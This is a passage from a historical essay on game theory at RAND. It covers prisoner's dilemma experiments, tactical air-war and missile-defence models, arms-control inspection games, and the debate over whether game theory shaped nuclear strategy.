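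Econlib (2013) reprints a story from the economist Barkley Rosser in which Nash was so upset by the players' failure to defect that he reportedly turned away from game theory. This is hearsay, and it fits badly with Nash's comment, in which he faulted the players for cooperating too little. He also went on to run experiments with Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor and Evar Nering on games with several players. In their report, which Roth describes, they advise experimenters not to keep the same players together, because people tend to treat a run of plays as a single, more complicated game.

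### Tucker's prisoners

The version of the game that became famous has only one round. Albert Tucker, Nash's supervisor at Princeton, saw the payoffs on Dresher's blackboard and wanted to explain them to psychologists at Stanford. Rasmusen (2005) dates Tucker's handout, "A Two-Person Dilemma", to May 1950. In the handout's story, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other gets a severe sentence. If both confess, both get shorter sentences, and if both keep quiet, they do better than that. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does. The handout did not use the name "prisoner's dilemma". The earliest known use of that name in print is in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

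The story of the two prisoners leaves out most of what happened at RAND. The suspects choose only once, so neither can retaliate, and they usually face identical prison terms, so they have no reason to quarrel over shares. Anyone who knows only the story will probably expect less cooperation than Flood and Dresher found.

Others had noticed the same structure at about that time. Nash's 1950 doctoral dissertation includes a game of this kind as one of six examples, without remarking on its significance. Raiffa ran informal experiments and found that neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects behaved as backward induction predicts. He apparently mentioned this in a 1951 report to the Office of Naval Research but left it out of the versions that were easier to find. The result from Alchian and Williams was therefore not peculiar to that pair, but for years hardly anyone could have known this.

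### Splitting the difference

*Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) reports six experiments and analyses of how people behave in bargaining and in games that are not zero-sum. One involved the sale of a used car. Suppose the seller would take anything above 400 dollars and the buyer would pay up to 600. Both gain from any price in between, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory does not specify which. Flood proposed a "split-the-difference principle", which here gives 500 dollars, and found that it worked satisfactorily in the experiments. Another problem was how to divide five parcels of objects fairly among five people who valued them differently, and what would happen if some of the people formed coalitions.

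Flood and Dresher thought that splitting the difference also described the 100-round game better than equilibrium did. Constant defection would have earned the players 50 cents in total, all of it going to Williams, and constant cooperation would have earned them $1.50. Splitting the extra dollar equally would give Alchian 50 cents and Williams $1, the same as they would get from constant cooperation. Alchian actually earned 40 cents, which is close to this, but Williams earned 65 cents, which is much closer to his equilibrium payoff of 50 cents. This is weak evidence for splitting the difference as a general rule.

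Splitting the difference is also difficult in practice, because the bargainers have to know the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. A seller whose minimum is 400 dollars will get a higher price by claiming it is 500. Flood's bargainers also made poor choices when they couldn't easily work out what an outcome was worth to them.

One of the six experiments suggested that people who face the same game repeatedly start near an equilibrium and then look for a better one. Alchian's play fits this pattern. In *On Game-Learning Theory and Some Decision-Making Experiments*, Flood moved further from the theory of rational players and borrowed a model that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller had developed to explain the behaviour of rats.

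### Why laboratories disagreed

By the end of the 1950s, other laboratories had run prisoner's dilemma experiments, and some found little cooperation even when the game was repeated. These results went against Luce and Raiffa's conjecture that reasonable people would cooperate in a repeated game. Lave's RAND paper, *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (1960), describes techniques that produced much more cooperation. Lave concluded that the results conflicted because economists and psychologists wanted to find out different things and so used different methods.

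Researchers disagreed about the effect of paying subjects. Roth notes that some of those who followed up Flood's work paid small sums and came to doubt whether these affected behavior any differently from imaginary payments. In bargaining experiments that Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker published in 1960, pairs had to agree on a price and a quantity. Pairs settled on the most profitable quantity more often when both members could see each other's payoffs as well as their own, and they also agreed more often on a price that gave them equal profits. When the experimenters increased the money pairs lost by missing the best quantity, the quantities they chose varied much less around it.

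In *Some Experimental Non-Zero Sum Games with Lack of Information About the Rules* (1962), Martin Shubik gave a class of Yale seniors six simple games and compared their choices with four solution concepts. The results favoured the non-cooperative equilibrium. So people do not cooperate at a single rate that the 60 rounds out of 100 at RAND could estimate, because how often they cooperate depends on details that a payoff table leaves out.

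### A later explanation

Backward induction requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on. In 1982 the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a small doubt can change the result. In their model, a player thinks the other might be following "tit for tat", which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Fully rational players can then cooperate in equilibrium until close to the end.

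The RAND payoffs show how small the doubt can be. To keep the sum simple, suppose Alchian thinks there is a chance *p* that Williams will cooperate until crossed and never again afterwards, and otherwise expects Williams to defect every time. Alchian can test this by cooperating in round 1, and going on only if Williams has cooperated too. With a constant defector, the test costs one cent. With a stubborn cooperator, it leads to 99 rounds of cooperation and a defection in the last, worth 50½ cents, when defecting at once would have brought only one cent. The test is worth making if

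49½*p* > 1 − *p*,

which is true once *p* is above about 2 per cent. An ordinary, selfish Williams who understands this has every reason to pass for the stubborn kind, and so cooperates as well, at least until there are too few rounds left for the reputation to be worth keeping.

Experiments with practised players show this pattern. EconPort's *The Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a 1986 study by Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker in which 35 subjects each played 25 ten-round games, with a new anonymous partner for every game. Experienced subjects typically cooperated until shortly before the end and then defected. A simple liking for cooperation does not easily explain this, because players who had it should also have cooperated in the last rounds. As Nash had expected in 1950, people behave in much the same way in long games of fixed length as in games with no fixed end, except in the last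 few rounds, according to the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

But reputation cannot be the whole explanation, since some people cooperate even in a single round with a stranger. A more serious problem is that the theory is now compatible with too many outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later work showed that small doubts about rationality can support equilibria with any level of cooperation. So can Nash's idea of a near-equilibrium, and models in which players have limited memory or computing power. Each of these can explain why Alchian and Williams cooperated 60 times, but a theorist could have explained 10 or 90 in the same way. According to the writer William Poundstone, whom the encyclopedia quotes, Flood and Dresher had hoped that somebody would resolve the dilemma with a better theory of non-zero-sum games, but nobody did.

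### From two colleagues to two states

Even a single pair of players, Alchian and Williams, can refute the claim that capable people who know the payoffs and the number of rounds will always defect. Few people were better qualified to understand the reasoning for defection. A strategist who relied on equilibrium to predict a rival's behaviour in a long contest had good reason to worry about this result.

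Anything more precise is much harder to apply to governments. Alchian and Williams both had the correct payoff table, which no two governments have. They also worked at the same institution, and each may have cared more about the other's good opinion than about 50 cents, in which case the pennies were not their real payoffs. And each was one person with one set of preferences, so Helmer's question about how a country can have a utility function did not come up.

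Military budgets are probably the closest match to the repeated game. Rivals set them every year, can see at least some of what the other side has done, and do not know of any last round. Nash's calculation suggests that restraint could last under those conditions, though the RAND game had a fixed end and so did not test this. In the logs, Williams took Alchian for a knave when Alchian meant to ask for a fairer share. Governments that have to judge each other's intentions from weapons programmes could easily make the same kind of mistake.

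When Williams cooperated and Alchian defected, Williams lost a cent and could retaliate in the next round. Their cooperation depended on this ability to retaliate, which a country may lose if it holds back and its enemy launches a surprise nuclear attack.

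## What was game theory used for, in tactics and in nuclear strategy?

Besides duels, mathematicians after the Second World War modelled air campaigns, submarine hunts, missile defences and the policing of arms treaties as games. Most of these models never changed a decision, but one about missile defence influenced American policy on nuclear war. Game models of when to threaten nuclear war and how to fight one were so rare that historians disagree about whether game theory played any part in nuclear strategy.

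### Air campaigns and divided forces

In a European war, air commanders on each side would have had to decide every day how many aircraft to send against enemy airfields, how many to keep for air defence and how many to use to support the army. *A Game Theory Analysis of Tactical Air War* (Berkovitz and Dresher, 1959) models this decision as a game in which both sides divide their aircraft again before each strike. Ground support contributes to the payoff directly. Attacks on airfields help by destroying aircraft that the enemy could use later, and air defence helps by weakening those attacks.

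A simple version without air defence shows how timing affects the choice. Suppose an aircraft that supports the army earns its side one point per strike, while an aircraft sent against airfields destroys half an enemy aircraft on average. Bombing airfields then saves half a point for each later strike. It is worth nothing in the last strike, as much as ground support when two strikes are still to come, and more when there are three or more to come. *Allocation of Two Types of Aircraft in Tactical Air War* solves a fuller game with bombers and fighters, and in its solution too, all aircraft support the army in the last strikes. To use this rule, though, a commander has to know roughly when the campaign will end.

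O'Neill credits Berkovitz and Dresher with stimulating decades of research, but names no decision that the research changed. Analysts who compared NATO and Warsaw Pact forces ignored the allocation of aircraft. A later computer program, TAC CONTENDER, was supposed to find the optimal strategy, until a counterexample in 1973 showed that it could fail to do so. But the air-war models repeatedly produced the same rule of thumb, that the stronger side should split its attack and the weaker side should concentrate on a single point chosen at random.

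Colonel Blotto games are also about dividing a force. The French mathematician Émile Borel described a simple one in 1921. Two players each divide one unit of force among three positions, and whoever has more at two of them wins. No fixed division is safe, because an opponent who knows it can abandon the position you hold most strongly and outnumber you at the other two. For example, if you put a third at each position, you lose to someone who puts a half at each of two. In 1950, Gross and Wagner found optimal mixed strategies, some of which randomize over a fractal set of divisions. The game had fewer military uses than people had expected. O'Neill's explanation is that two sides rarely meet at several places at once, each with numbers the other did not foresee.

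### Hunting and hiding

Research on pursuit games in the 1950s was meant to improve defence against atomic bombers. It founded the theory of differential games, a branch of mathematics in which players steer continuously. The theory was much less useful to pilots, because real dogfights involve complete turns, which make the mathematics too complicated, and because the aircraft being chased is trying to become the chaser. It worked better for interceptor missiles and manoeuvring warheads, which meet so briefly that simple equations describe their motion. But O'Neill noted in 1990 that the only manoeuvring warheads that faced any interceptors were British ones aimed at Moscow.

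Rufus Isaacs also studied a bomber attacking a battleship that can move back and forth along a line. The captain sees the bomb leave the aircraft but can't tell where it will land. If the blast is small compared with the stretch of water the ship can reach, both sides should choose a point in that stretch about equally at random. The problem becomes much harder if the captain doesn't know when the bomb was dropped, because the ship then has to be unpredictable all the time.

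Hunting submarines may have been the first real military problem that anyone tried to solve with game theory. Philip Morse, who had overseen the US Navy's wartime anti-submarine research group, considered a submarine that must pass through a corridor and spend a certain amount of time on the surface. Searchers detect it more easily where the corridor is narrow. The submarine can't always surface in the widest stretch, because the searchers would wait there, so both sides need mixed strategies. One author claimed in 1968 that this theory was decisive in the Battle of the Atlantic. Judging from accounts published later, O'Neill thinks it probably never directed a real decision.

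For years, one of the neatest examples was the German defeat near Avranches, in Normandy, in 1944. Haywood, in 1950 and 1954, and Brams, in 1975, analysed it as a game between an American commander and a German one, and the outcome seemed to owe a lot to the American's foresight. Documents released later showed that the Allies had intercepted Hitler's message to his general. The models therefore did not fit the battle, because in them each side chooses without knowing what the other has decided. In the bomber example at the start of this history, the commander can count on a 60 per cent chance of getting through, but one who had read the defender's orders would have at least an 80 per cent chance.

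The clearest case of soldiers using a mixed strategy comes from British convoys in Malaya, and it required no mathematicians. Insurgents could either storm a convoy or snipe at it, and each threat called for a different formation. Each day the British officer in charge hid a piece of grass in one hand, and a comrade's guess at which hand held it determined the formation.

### Setting a price for each city

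The strongest evidence that game theory changed policy comes from missile defence. The Prim-Read method for target defence was not a RAND invention. *Integer Prim-Read Solutions to a Class of Target Defense Problems* (Burr, Falk and Karr, 1983) attributes it to R. C. Prim and W. T. Read, who developed it in the late 1950s and early 1960s at Bell Telephone Laboratories and the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

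In the Prim-Read model, a defender stations interceptors at targets, and each interceptor can protect only its own target. The attacker knows where the interceptors are and how the defender will fire them. Warheads arrive one after another, and the defender doesn't know how many will come. The defender can limit the average damage per warhead but not the total damage, since a large enough attack will exceed any limit.

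For example, suppose each interceptor always stops one warhead, three cities are worth 6, 3 and 1, and the defender wants no warhead to do more than one unit of damage on average. The first city needs five interceptors, so that the attacker must use six warheads to destroy it. The second needs two and the third needs none. An attacker with four warheads can then destroy at most 4 units of value, and one with ten can destroy all 10. If the defender put all seven interceptors around the first city instead, two warheads could destroy the other two cities, which are worth 4 together. The first arrangement keeps damage within the defender's limit for an attack of any size, so the defender doesn't need to know how many missiles the enemy has.

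Real interceptors miss. If each fails with probability *q*, and the defender fires *d*₁ at the first warhead, *d*₂ at the second and so on, the probability that *k* warheads destroy the target is

1 − (1 − *q*^*d*₁)(1 − *q*^*d*₂) … (1 − *q*^*d*ₖ).

In an example from Burr and colleagues, *q*, the chance that an interceptor misses, is 0.6, and the defender allows each warhead to destroy at most a third of the target's value on average. Two interceptors would let the first warhead through 36 per cent of the time, which is above that limit, so the defender fires three, which cuts the figure to about 22 per cent. The defender fires two at the second warhead, which keeps the combined chance that the target is destroyed to about 50 per cent, within the two-thirds allowed for two warheads. The defender fires none at the third, because the limit for three warheads is the target's whole value.

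This is a zero-sum game in which the defender moves first and openly, so neither side needs to randomise. O'Neill thinks the most questionable assumption is that the attacker knows the firing plan. Without that assumption, the solution would require mixed strategies, which were unfamiliar to the analysts working on missile defence.

### General Kent's study

Glenn Kent was an Air Force brigadier general working for Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering. In 1964 he directed a study of how to limit the damage from a Soviet nuclear attack. The options were fallout shelters, defences against bombers and missiles, and strikes on Soviet missiles before launch. The 21 January version, *Damage Limiting* (1964), describes missile defence as forcing the attacker to use a certain number of missiles against each defended area, and uses the Prim-Read method to set that number.

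Enforcing the prices was expensive. Without missile defence, 37 per cent of American industry would survive an attack on cities by 400 reliable Soviet missiles. Defending 15 areas would raise the figure to 45 per cent, and defending 60 areas, at a cost of about 30 billion dollars, would raise it to 57 per cent. For each missile the Soviet Union added, at about 25 million dollars, the United States would have to spend another 80 million on defences to keep half of its industry intact, or 500 million to keep 80 per cent intact.

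The study also shows that a one-sided analysis, which assumed that Soviet planners would keep to their old target list after the defences were built, could have overstated the value of those defences about fivefold. If the Soviet Union attacked the most valuable cities in order, using as many missiles as each required, a 15-billion-dollar programme of shelters and defences could save as much as 35 per cent of industry. But the Soviet planners' best option was to hit undefended places first and attack defended cities only when no other target was worth as much per missile. Against that attack, the same programme would save about 7 per cent.

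The January study concluded that every method, including missile defence, had a role, and that the right mix depended on the budget. Pre-emptive strikes improved the figures considerably as long as the Soviet Union kept three missiles at each launch site, but much of this gain would disappear if it spread them out.

The case against large defences emerged later in the year. In his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent (2008) describes figures from *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces*, dated 8 September 1964. Saving 70 per cent of the population would cost 28 billion dollars, including 12.8 billion for missile defence. The published figures implied that the United States would have to spend only 80 cents for every dollar the Soviet Union spent on attack. Kent's team then realised that they had understated this ratio by converting Soviet costs at the official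 rouble exchange rate. The corrected ratio was about 2 to 1, and probably 6 to 1 for saving 90 per cent.

Kent briefed Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, with the corrected figures. McNamara said that the United States would probably not win this race and should avoid it. He added that even if 70 per cent of the population survived, critics would point to some 60 million dead. He concluded that the United States should negotiate a treaty to limit nationwide defences, which might allow limits on offensive weapons too. "Limiting damage" disappeared from that year's statement of strategic objectives.

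The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty came eight years later, in 1972, and before then McNamara himself announced a limited missile defence. O'Neill calls the treaty probably the greatest success of arms control and says that Kent's study promoted the case for it. In 2001 the United States decided to withdraw from it.

Game theory's contribution to the study was Prim-Read theory, which gave Kent a defensible estimate of what interceptors could do against an enemy who adapts. Without it, the Army could have argued for a much more optimistic one. The rest of the study was ordinary systems analysis. Kent's team plotted survival against spending for each method and used a ruler to find where an extra dollar on each would add equally to survival. The correction for the rouble changed the conclusion more than any refinement of the game could have. O'Neill also notes that Kent had associated with the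 economist Thomas Schelling at Harvard and had written on the mathematics of conflict, so someone who understood the theory happened to be in a position to use it.

A few years later, Kent used worst-case reasoning to defend a decision others had already made. Three Pentagon analysts had called it "ridiculous" that the nuclear war plan assigned 200 warheads to 40 suspected missile-defence sites around Tallinn, in Estonia. Intelligence estimates of an interceptor's chance of success ran from 20 to 80 per cent, and Kent said that planners should prepare for 80. He calculated that 694 out of 1,000 warheads would then reach other targets if the planners aimed five at each site, compared with 520 if they aimed none at the sites. The critics gave up. If the chance of success had been only 20 per cent, however, by the same method one warhead per site would have been best and would have let 938 through,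 compared with 800 for five per site.

### One inspection for two suspicious events

In the early 1960s, talks on a nuclear test ban stalled over how many inspections to allow each year. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. In the RAND memorandum *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) worked out how an inspector should use a limited number of visits to check a series of events, such as tremors that might be earthquakes or secret tests.

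Suppose there will be two suspicious events and the treaty permits one inspection. The inspected state violates the treaty at most once, and, as *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) explains in setting out Dresher's rules, it can count the inspector's visits. Let the inspector's payoff be +1 for a caught violation, −1 for an undetected one and 0 if there is no violation. The game is zero-sum. At the first event, the payoffs are:

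| | State violates now | State waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits now | +1 | −1 |
| Inspector saves the visit | −1 | 0 |

The payoffs in the right-hand column depend on what happens at the second event. If the inspector has already used the visit, the state can safely violate, and the payoff is −1. If the inspector still has the visit, a violation would be caught, so the state complies and the payoff is 0.

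Suppose the inspector visits the first event with probability *x*. If the state violates at once, the average payoff is *x* − (1 − *x*), or 2*x* − 1. If it waits, the average is −*x*. The two averages are equal when *x* = 1/3, and both are then −1/3, the value of the game. The state should also violate at the first event with probability 1/3. When both sides play this way, the inspector catches a violation one time in nine. Four times in nine a violation goes undetected, and four times in nine there is none. It makes sense for the inspector to save the visit two times in three because the threat of inspection prevents violations only while the visit is unused.

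One can solve longer games by working backwards in the same way. With *n* events and *m* inspections, where *m* is less than *n*, the value is

−C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)],

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For ten suspicious events a year, this gives about −0.48 with three inspections and −0.04 with seven, so the two governments' positions would have been far apart in practice. With a hundred events the values are −0.94 and −0.86, and neither quota would have been much of a deterrent. The disagreement over seven or three therefore mattered a great deal or very little, depending on how well seismologists could rule out earthquakes beforehand.

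The payoffs are also doubtful, because a government that wants the treaty to work may not prefer catching a violation to having none. If the inspector values both at 0, the inspector's average payoff in equilibrium is −1/2. The inspector can raise it to about −1/3 by announcing in advance a probability of early inspection slightly above 1/3 and sticking to it, because the state then prefers to wait. Michael Maschler worked out this advantage of public commitment in papers published in 1966 and 1967.

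O'Neill's survey gives no sign that any of this affected the test-ban talks, which ended without a complete ban. But later researchers used the theory to study the monitoring of nuclear materials under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the survey *Inspection games in arms control*, they then used it to study the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons.

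### Did game theory shape nuclear strategy?

Many historians have thought that game theory influenced nuclear strategy. Freedman wrote in his history of nuclear strategy that until the mid-1960s the use of matrices was "the sine qua non of a serious strategist". The journalist Fred Kaplan connected game theory at RAND with the nuclear strategists who worked there, and the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz suggested that game theory became the "operational codebook" of the Kennedy administration. A more recent chapter, *The Science of Strategy*, describes game theory and systems analysis as RAND's two signature methods and the basis of much of its theorising about deterrence.

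O'Neill calls this a myth. He argues that a game model should at least state its assumptions precisely and derive the best strategies for the parties. By that standard, almost no game models of international relations or grand strategy from RAND have been found. His bibliography lists about 20 publications with game models of international relations from the 1960s and 180 from the 1980s, so most of the work came after the main ideas of nuclear strategy were in place.

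People who knew the strategists also said that they rarely used game theory. Hedley Bull, a scholar of international relations who associated with them, wrote in 1967 that most civilian strategists had never used it and "would be at a loss to give any account of it". Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, which Herman Kahn helped to found after leaving RAND, estimated in 1965 that the institute's reports, including secret ones, might fill twenty feet of shelf, but that the pages discussing any concept from game theory could be counted on one hand. In 1971, Roy Licklider published a survey of 177 nuclear strategists outside government, only two of whom were mathematicians.

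This evidence varies in strength. Strategists didn't have to be mathematicians to use game theory, since Schelling, an economist, used it. Brennan was describing Hudson, not RAND, and by 1965 strategists had some reason to distance themselves from a method that critics were attacking. But his count is specific, includes work that outsiders couldn't see, and agrees with the published record.

O'Neill also looked up the sources that other writers cited for game theory's influence. Many were about systems analysis or war games, in which people act out a conflict. Some were tactical studies, and others only compared world politics to poker or chess. Kaplan gave the example of Albert Wohlstetter, the RAND analyst who warned that American bomber bases near the Soviet Union were vulnerable to surprise attack. Wohlstetter had considered what the enemy might do, but generals had been doing that long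 before von Neumann developed game theory.

Other citations led to tables of payoffs that the writers had not analysed as games. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg and Glenn Snyder published models of deterrence in which a government assigns probabilities to the enemy's moves and picks the action with the best average result. In the bomber example, the commander might guess that the defender covers the northern route 70 per cent of the time. Flying south would then give a 68 per cent chance of getting through and flying north only 44 per cent, so the commander would fly south. This is decision theory, which uses mathematics that is centuries old. In game theory, the analyst works out the enemy's probabilities from the enemy's own incentives. An influential 1974 book on deterrence presented Snyder's model without the probabilities, which made it look like an early game model.

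### Chicken

The game most closely associated with nuclear crises turns out to be a late arrival. Two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses face. With some invented payoffs, the first driver's listed first, the game is:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

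Unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, each driver wants to do the opposite of the other. In two of the equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each driver goes straight with probability 1/10, so they crash one time in a hundred. If the payoff for a crash is −100 instead of −10, each goes straight one time in a hundred and they crash one time in ten thousand. That is reassuring only if both drivers know the payoffs and calculate correctly.

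Freedman presented this table as one that early analysts used, but O'Neill traced it to 1965, when Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist and peace activist, defined Chicken in its familiar form. In 1957, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, another campaigner against nuclear weapons, had compared the arms race to the teenage dare. Schelling and Kahn discussed his comparison in their early work, but without a table of payoffs.

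This helps explain why the histories conflict. *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (by Erickson and five co-authors, reviewed by Weintraub) closely connects thinking about nuclear war with the game of Chicken and mentions the Hudson Institute's studies of the game. Brennan found almost no game theory in Hudson's reports. Both accounts can be right if Hudson's analysts discussed Chicken as a story and never wrote down payoffs or looked for an equilibrium.

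### The nearest thing to a game of nuclear war

RAND made one ambitious attempt to apply game theory to nuclear strategy, a 1959 report by Herbert Goldhamer, Andrew Marshall and Nathan Leites. It dealt with counterforce policy, which means aiming at the enemy's weapons instead of its cities. The three men drew a tree of several stages showing how a nuclear war might unfold, and asked their RAND colleagues to estimate how Soviet leaders would value the possible outcomes.

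O'Neill considers this probably the most influential game-like analysis of a specific situation, but it was not a complete game. The report left out some of the payoffs and probabilities, including the payoff for an American surrender, and did not derive optimal strategies.

That omission matters because an analyst solves such a tree by backward induction. Suppose a Soviet strike has destroyed most American bombers, and the president can either surrender or retaliate and suffer a second strike. Let retaliation be worth −100 to the United States. If surrender is worth −50, the president surrenders, and a Soviet planner who knows this may decide to attack. If surrender is worth −150, the president retaliates, which may be enough to deter the attack. Without a value for surrender, the analyst cannot tell whether the American threat to retaliate is believable, which is the main question in deterrence.

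Supplying it would have been difficult for both political and measurement reasons. The Soviet payoffs that the authors did include were opinions collected from their colleagues, who were American strategists. These opinions did not answer Helmer's old question about countries and utility functions.

Apart from this report, O'Neill finds game models in only two publications from the classic literature on nuclear strategy: a 1958 article on deterrence by Morton Kaplan and Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling's book, which became famous, included a model of surprise attack and small tables that illustrated trust and promises. Schelling did not claim to have derived his views on strategy from the mathematics, but O'Neill thinks that printing the views and the mathematics side by side helped spread the myth.

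### Influence without models

In 1964, Rapoport argued that the mere existence of a formal theory of conflict encouraged people to expect that pure reasoning could solve the dilemmas of nuclear weapons. He did not claim that strategists had solved games to reach their conclusions.

Green, a critic at the time, suggested in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* that a conclusion seems more substantial if someone has calculated it from premises than if it is a personal opinion. Green thought that the public treated the academic strategists as experts because of their connection with a science, and that this made opponents of nuclear deterrence look biased or ignorant. Some strategists said they used game theory only to give academic examples of strategic reasoning, but Green noticed that the examples always favoured policies the strategists already supported.

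Rapoport's claim is compatible with O'Neill's evidence, since a theory can lend prestige to people who never use it, but it is much harder to test. To show that false confidence affected policy, one would need to find a decision that officials made because they thought a science of strategy supported it, and neither Rapoport's argument nor Green's depends on identifying one. There are signs that people had hopes for game theory. A Pentagon analyst was quoted in 1949 as saying, "We hope it will work", just as people had hoped in 1942 that the atomic bomb would. But some of the people who understood the theory best did not rely on it in politics. O'Neill reports that von Neumann avoided game concepts when thinking about international affairs and that Morgenstern's political writings contained no models.

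*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* argues more generally that researchers in many fields came to treat rationality as something that could be written down as rules. Game theory was one source of this attitude, along with linear programming and utility theory. This is a plausible account of how researchers thought at the time, but it cannot show that a particular strategy came from a game-theoretic model.

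### Tried and failed, or hardly tried?

RAND's analysts built and solved many game models of tactics. Some solutions were too hard to compute, some fitted few real battles, and changes in technology made others less relevant. There were hardly any complete models of nuclear strategy to judge, so it would be wrong to say that the analysts tested such models and found that they gave bad advice.

O'Neill, a game theorist surveying his own field, stressed how few attempts there had been because he worried that the belief that game theory had already been "tried and left behind" was discouraging new work. But the small number of attempts doesn't show that game theory would have worked if more people had tried it. RAND had the mathematicians, the money and a sponsor who wanted answers, and Goldhamer, Marshall and Leites got as far as drawing the game tree. O'Neill notes that military models deal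 with things one can count and usually have a clear aim, such as destroying bombers, while a conflict between states may have no definite end and no obvious unit of gain. If able people kept stopping before they had a complete game, the lack of models is some evidence of how hard they were to build.

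## Why did RAND's analysts lose confidence in game theory?

In January 1964 Norman Dalkey told a meeting on missile simulations in Washington that RAND's early effort in game theory had been large, but that enthusiasm had faded rather quickly and military applications had become rare. He said this was because games with interesting military content were too hard to compute and because nuclear war is not zero-sum. Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economics division, had also objected in 1960 that nobody knew the numbers a game needs.

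### Too many plans

A strategy has to cover every situation that could come up, so even simple games can have an enormous number of strategies. If each side in an air campaign divides its aircraft among airfield attack, air defence and ground support in steps of a tenth, it can do so in 66 ways. A plan for two strikes has to fix the first division, and then a second division for each of the 66 the enemy might have chosen for the first strike. That makes 66⁶⁷ possible plans, a number with 122 digits.

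Working backwards helps, as it did in Dresher's inspection game. The analyst solves the last strike first, once for each way the earlier strikes could have gone. For two strikes, this means solving 4,356 small games before starting on the first strike. Each further strike multiplies that number by 4,356, unless different histories leave the same forces remaining. If the two sides can't see what each other has done, the analyst can't break the game up this way.

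Dalkey recalled that no one ever found a powerful method for computing optimal strategies in complex games. Games in which each side could both attack and defend looked hopeless to solve, even with the best computers. RAND's analysts played one air-war game on an analogue computer and then moved it to an IBM 701, which ran a large sample of strategies for each side. They picked out the good strategies by inspection, and found an exact solution only for a simplified version of the game.

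Dalkey did not object in principle to simplifying, which is normal in science. But a physicist who leaves out friction knows roughly how much difference it makes, and Dalkey thought military science was too undeveloped to justify its simplifications in that way. Real battles were too rare to serve as tests, and field exercises were a doubtful imitation of war and gave ambiguous results. He concluded that the solution of a military game was only a hypothesis.

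### Minimax and deterrence

The other problem, which faster computers would not have solved, was applying game theory to strategy. According to *Explaining the Long Peace*, few people objected when analysts applied the theory to tactics, but there was a backlash when they applied it to strategy. Even Morgenstern joined the critics in 1961.

*Uncertainties in Operations Research* (Hitch, 1960) explained what goes wrong when analysts model a conflict as zero-sum. Suppose the United States can spend money either on shelters or on protecting its bombers against surprise attack. Peace is worth 0 to the United States, and in a war it loses 60 with shelters and 100 without them. In a zero-sum model, the Soviet Union gains whatever the United States loses, so it attacks whichever option the United States chooses. The minimax choice is therefore to buy the shelters and lose 60.

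In a non-zero-sum version of the game, the Soviet leaders have their own payoffs. Peace is worth 0 to them too, but they gain 20 from a war if they destroy the American bombers on the ground and lose 100 if the bombers survive and retaliate. If the United States protects its bombers, and the Soviet leaders believe it would use them, they prefer peace and the United States loses nothing. An analyst who assumed a zero-sum game could not have found this strategy, because in that game the enemy wants war as much as the United States wants to avoid it.

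Critics often called minimax too conservative. Hitch thought it had a more serious flaw for dealing with the Soviet Union, which was that it ignored deterrence, the strategy almost everyone preferred. He also doubted that small adjustments to a minimax solution could fix this, because the whole problem usually changes when opponents share an interest.

Communication is a good example. In the bomber game at the start of this history, the commander has to hide the route and is safest not knowing it until the last moment. Hitch joked that a commander who lived by this rule would put the command post in Las Vegas. Deterrence calls for nearly the opposite. A government has to convince its enemy that its bombers would survive an attack, without revealing anything that would help destroy them. "You don't keep your ability to retaliate a secret," Hitch said. If the enemy mistakenly fears a surprise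 attack, the most urgent task may be to persuade it that none is coming.

These objections apply to minimax, not to all game theory. The shelters and bombers example is itself a small non-zero-sum game that backward induction solves. Hitch's talk does not mention Nash equilibrium. He said that analysts had usable solutions only for two-person zero-sum games, and he doubted that anyone in his generation would find neat solutions for the rest. He thought the outcomes of those other games depended on psychological and sociological factors that nobody could yet describe mathematically, a point Schelling had recently been stressing.

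Dalkey complained that theorists' solutions to games that were not zero-sum usually required some form of cooperation, which seemed out of place in a war.

### The reluctant duelist

Daniel Ellsberg questioned minimax even for zero-sum games. He had written his undergraduate thesis at Harvard on von Neumann and Morgenstern's contributions to decision theory, and developed it into two articles, including *Theory of the Reluctant Duelist* (1956), before he joined RAND.

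In the bomber game, for example, a commander who is certain that the defender is tossing a fair coin has the same chance of success on either route, so the commander has no reason to prefer the one-in-three rule to flying north every night. The rule only protects against a defender who can predict what the commander will do.

A commander who accepts this protection may miss a chance to do better. In the earlier example, a commander who correctly guesses that the defender favours the north can raise the chance of success from 60 to 68 per cent by flying south. If the guess is wrong and the defender is waiting in the south, the chance drops to 40 per cent. Whether to risk 20 points to gain 8 depends on how much the commander trusts the information, and taking the risk is not obviously irrational.

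Von Neumann and Morgenstern had defended minimax partly by imagining a complete theory of rational play that both players know. Each player must then expect his opponent to work out which strategy he will use, and only minimax strategies are safe against an opponent who has worked it out. Ellsberg replied that this argument does not prove that such a theory exists, or that a real opponent follows it. He thought minimax was good advice for a "reluctant duelist" who has to fight and wants above all to limit the damage, but that other reasonable people might prefer to act on their beliefs about their opponent.

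Even if Ellsberg is right, minimax is still a sensible policy for some military problems. For example, Kahn and Mann's instructor, who expects the enemy to get hold of the lecture notes, should still teach a mixed strategy. But Ellsberg's argument undermines the larger claim that game theory had discovered what rational conflict is. A planner who gives up minimax also needs a replacement, and the usual one requires probabilities.

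### Missing numbers

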